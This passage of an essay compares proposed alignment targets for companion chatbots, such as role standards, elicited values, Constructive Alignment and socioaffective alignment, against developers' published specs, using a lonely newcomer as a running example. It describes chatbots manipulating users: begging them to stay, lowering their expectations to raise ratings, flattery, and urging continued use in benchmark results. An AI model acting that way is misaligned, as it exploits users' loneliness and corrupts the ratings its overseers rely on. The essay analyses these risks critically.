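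Whether the standard requires this depends on who negotiates it. Companion makers might want the role to include availability at any hour, while doctors might want a limit on late-night use. Li points out that even within one hospital, nurses may emphasise care for the whole person while physicians emphasise accurate diagnosis and treatment. Averaging their answers could produce a standard that suits neither job.

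Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes give extra weight to the people a system is most likely to harm. Suppose 90 of 100 raters like a reply that begs the user to stay, and the ten who object have all struggled to stop using a companion chatbot. If all votes counted equally, the reply would pass. The developers could instead select more raters like the ten, or judge the reply by the strongest objection to it. The second rule protects a minority well, but it gives a veto to anyone who objects strongly enough. That is easier to defend when a reply begs the user to stay than when the objection is about a small matter of style.

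Training a chatbot to meet a standard for its role weakens its incentive to influence users only if those users don't score it. If the newcomer rated how good a companion the chatbot was, the chatbot could raise its score by lowering the newcomer's expectations of a companion. Independent raters who read the conversations would be harder to influence, but they wouldn't see how the rest of the newcomer's week went.

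### Asking for reasons

The newcomer's preference for longer talks doesn't show what they value about them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord et al., 2024) proposes a way to find out by asking people. It defines values as the criteria people use in a choice and care about for more than their usefulness. In its method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews people about a hard case and helps them write a "values card" that describes what they would attend to.

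One case concerned how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. According to Edelman and colleagues, some participants began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they thought about things like whether the girl could talk to a mentor with more life experience, and how her choice related to her faith. People who disagree about abortion could agree that these considerations matter.

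Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in the same situation would become wiser. Each judgement adds a link to the moral graph, which records the situation, the first card and the card that people consider wiser. The researchers use the pattern of links to identify the values a chatbot should follow in that situation.

For the companion chatbot, the situation might be a lonely person who asks for another hour. One card might describe being there whenever the person calls, and a second might describe noticing whether the talks help the person face other people. If most participants thought that moving from the first to the second made someone wiser, the chatbot would ask how the week had gone before agreeing to the extra hour. Like Khader's advice to ask the deprived families what the cash was for, this can bring out reasons that don't appear in a record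 of choices.

Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is good evidence that people who disagree can accept the method, but it doesn't show that a chatbot following the winning values would treat anyone better. Klingefjord also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, so the paper's praise for the method isn't independent.

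Edelman and colleagues exclude acquiring wealth from their definition of a value because people want it for the sake of something else, but the same is true of many things people need. Someone may care about sleep only because they can't work without it, and a list of their values could then leave sleep out. The interviews also depend on a language model that suggests wording and may influence the answers. Someone who has adapted to being alone may sincerely describe self-reliance as their deepest value. Other participants' views could correct for that adaptation, unless most of them had adapted in the same way.

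*Full-Stack Alignment* is more useful on how the chatbot's maker earns its money, which the other proposals largely neglect. The company tracks a user's wish for connection as a count of active users, and its investors track it as quarterly revenue, so a chatbot that understood the wish perfectly might still have to keep the number of active users high. Edelman and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could bargain for thousands of consumers at once and pay suppliers according to how much their customers benefited. The chatbot's maker would then earn more when newcomers made friends than when they stayed up talking to the chatbot. Someone would still have to measure the benefit in a way the maker couldn't manipulate, and Edelman and colleagues describe work on the whole approach as mostly theoretical so far.

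### Limits on how wants may change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran assume that a system will change what people want. They distinguish four layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and general values. The system aims for the person's well-being, which includes flourishing and satisfied preferences. Nobody can observe well-being directly, so the system has to estimate it, and five rules restrict how it may act on the estimate.

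| Rule | What it requires | For the companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between the four layers low | Avoid feeding a nightly want that defeats the wish for friends |
| Reflective endorsement | The person should approve of the course of events at the end | Aim for a year that the newcomer won't regret |
| Bounded influence | Limit how far preferences move from a baseline | Don't greatly reduce the newcomer's interest in people |
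| Epistemic integrity | Don't increase factual errors that affect preferences | Don't confirm the false belief that the choir holds auditions |
| Empowerment | Keep options open when unsure what the person wants | Help the newcomer to stay in touch with people |

These rules would catch much of what goes wrong when a chatbot learns from approval alone, but resignation can satisfy the first two. A newcomer who gives up on friendship no longer has a nightly want that conflicts with a deeper wish, so their preferences have become more coherent, as the fox's did when he decided the grapes were sour. They may also approve of the whole year when they look back on it.

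The rule on bounded influence has to prevent this. Let Δ(t) be the gap, in week t, between what the person wants and what they would be expected to want under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran require that

Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ in every week

Suppose the newcomer's wish for company is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and would stay there under the baseline, but the chatbot lowers it by 0.02 a week. The weekly gaps add up to 0.9 after nine weeks and 1.1 after ten. If the budget B is 1, the chatbot breaks the rule in the tenth week.

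The budget treats welcome changes the same way, and any lasting change will eventually exceed a fixed budget. If the chatbot introduced the newcomer to singing and permanently raised their interest in it by 0.1, that change would use up the budget in ten weeks and exceed it in the eleventh, even if the chatbot never mentioned singing again.

Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but their formula limits how large the gap may be at any one time. If δ is 0.1, the chatbot may lower the newcomer's wish for company by 0.1 in a single week, while a drift of 0.02 a week exceeds the limit in week six. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each week's gap with the previous week's. This is an easy change, and they present the mathematics as a sketch.

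The choice of baseline is a deeper problem. The paper allows it to vary, so that a teaching system might have a human tutor as its baseline. It also concedes that a baseline of no intervention is not enough where someone's preferences already reflect harm, such as addiction or discrimination. If the newcomer had already stopped wanting company, the rule would protect their wish at its low level of 0.2. A floor of needs would require the system to help them spend time with people again, which might well raise the wish to 0.8 and break the rule. The developers could avoid the conflict by choosing a baseline in which the newcomer has friends, but they would choose it because they thought friends were good for the newcomer.

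### Needs inside the relationship

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) include needs more directly in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean how an AI system behaves within the social and psychological world it creates with its user, where each influences the other. They expect that as AI systems become more personal and autonomous, people will increasingly see their interactions with them as relationships.

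They describe three dilemmas for such relationships: how to balance well-being now against well-being later, how to protect people's autonomy, and how to provide companionship while preserving ties with other people. The newcomer faces all three on the same evening. An extra hour would comfort them tonight but leave them less time to sleep, the decision is theirs, and the comfort may make them less likely to look for friends.

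Kirk and colleagues frame these dilemmas in terms of basic psychological needs and argue that a system should support people's social nature instead of exploiting it. The chatbot would then have a reason to encourage the newcomer's friendships even after the newcomer had lost interest in them. This target is less definite than the five rules in *Constructive Alignment* because it identifies the conflicts without specifying how much sleep or autonomy a person should give up for an hour of comfort. But it is based on psychological evidence, and it covers the person's relationship with the chatbot over months, which ratings of single replies don't capture.

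Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues extend the idea from needs to flourishing in *Positive Alignment*. They compare most safety work to a map of places to avoid. A chatbot can avoid them all, by never giving dangerous advice or insulting anyone, and still fail to help its user. Laukkonen and colleagues want developers to add destinations to the map, such as health, meaning and close relationships, and to let people and communities choose among them.

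Proponents of combined targets hope to avoid paternalism by relying on users' consent. One user might want a system that just follows instructions, while another might authorise it to hold them to their long-term goals. For example, a newcomer could ask a chatbot in the first week to keep encouraging them to meet people. The chatbot could then bring this up months later without imposing anyone else's idea of a good life. But people who have already given up on something are the least likely to ask for help with it, so consent doesn't protect them from the effects of having adapted their preferences to their circumstances.

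### How the proposals compare

| Target | Does it resist adaptation to deprivation? | Does it remove the influence incentive? | Who can overrule the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed preferences | Only where better information or reasoning would change the want | No | Whoever decides what counts as informed |
| Floor of needs | Yes, up to the floor, if needs are measured separately from wants | No, though it limits what the system can gain | Whoever sets the floor |
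| Kazeev and Phan's floor | Only where false or flattering answers cause it | No, but it forbids deception as a method | Designers, on accuracy, honesty and law |
| Role standards | Only if the standard covers it | Only if the system can't influence the people who score it | The people who agree the standard |
| Elicited values | Partly, because reasons can reveal it | No | The participants whose values others judge wiser |
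| Constructive Alignment | No, if the baseline already contains it | No, but it caps the change | Designers, who choose the baseline and the limits |
| Socioaffective alignment | Yes, if the system can tell when psychological needs are unmet | No, but it treats the influence as a central problem | Depends on how designers weigh autonomy against other needs |
| Positive alignment by consent | Only for people who ask for help | No | Nobody without consent, apart from safety limits |

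Only the two targets that include needs clearly resist adaptation, because they alone give the system a reason to look past what the person now wants. Their drawback, shown in the last column, is that someone other than the newcomer has to set a floor or weigh one need against another.

No target fully removes the influence incentive in every case, so a developer worried about it would have to combine several. A floor of needs could keep company among the chatbot's goals for the newcomer, an honesty constraint could forbid the chatbot from lying to achieve that goal, and a cap could limit the pressure it applies. The newcomer could still make the final decision on any particular evening. This combination seems to me more defensible than any single target, but the example with the baseline shows that its parts can conflict, so developers would have to decide in advance which part takes priority.

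### What developers have written

Developers' documents already mix these targets. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes the aim as helping people thrive in the ways they want. OpenAI writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

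For someone who uses ChatGPT to fix spreadsheets, these measures probably agree, but they can differ for a companion chatbot. Suppose that, of 100 newcomers who use one version of a chatbot, 90 still return daily after three months and 20 have made friends. With another version, 40 return daily and 60 have made friends. The first version does better on return visits. Both gave people a chat in the evening, but the second did more to relieve the loneliness that made them want one. Which version did more of what people came for therefore depends on whether we describe that as a chat or as relief from loneliness. OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' because people who get real help will want more of it. That argument is less convincing for a product that may succeed when people no longer need it.

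OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. An earlier update, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, bases the assistant on a person of high integrity who helps users to "make their own best decisions". The assistant should avoid steering people with an agenda, but work out their goals and give critical feedback where appropriate. This is close to the role standard that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. In late 2025 OpenAI came closer to naming a need when it added a section on users' ties with other people, under which its models should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

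Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* explains that when instructions conflict, the Model Spec also puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. If the maker of a companion chatbot told the model to keep conversations going, the newcomer's request for a reminder at midnight would rank below that instruction unless one of OpenAI's rules protected it. The choice between preferences and needs therefore matters less to this newcomer than which rules the maker can't change.

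In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, in which it asks Claude to consider what a person is asking for, the goal behind the request, their right to make decisions about their own life, and their well-being, including in the long term. Anthropic accepts people relying on Claude if they would endorse doing so on reflection. When someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

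The test of endorsement on reflection comes from the informed-preference tradition, while concern for long-term well-being is closer to interests and needs. The two would usually lead to the same answer, but they would conflict if a newcomer, after careful thought, wanted no company except Claude's and was slowly becoming ill from isolation. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement than on fixed rules in such cases, so the text alone doesn't determine what Claude would do.

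### From written rules to behaviour

Publishing such rules has some value even before anyone tests them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to know how and why an AI system treats them as it does, so that they can question it. Users can object to a published rule about emotional reliance, which they couldn't do if it were only a tendency hidden in a reward model.

A model can fail to follow a written rule. OpenAI's guidance already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. By then, according to Maginative, OpenAI had also begun testing how well its models followed the Model Spec. Such tests can show whether a model's replies match the Spec, but not whether the Spec caused the match, because developers change many parts of training at once.

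Models scored poorly on ImpactBench at not urging users to keep talking, and on HumaneBench once they were told to disregard well-being. These results are a reason for caution, but they can't show that the models' written rules are useless, because neither shows how a model would have behaved without them.

A developer could test what a rule does by training two copies of a model that differed only in whether the training included the passage on long-term well-being. Testers would then hold the same conversations with both, including some in which the company's instructions conflicted with the passage. If the replies were the same, the passage would have had no visible effect. If they differed, the developer could randomly assign consenting newcomers to one copy or the other and compare how isolated the two groups were six months later. Training and testing the copies would take a laboratory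 a few weeks, but only the trial with newcomers could show whether the passage had helped anyone.
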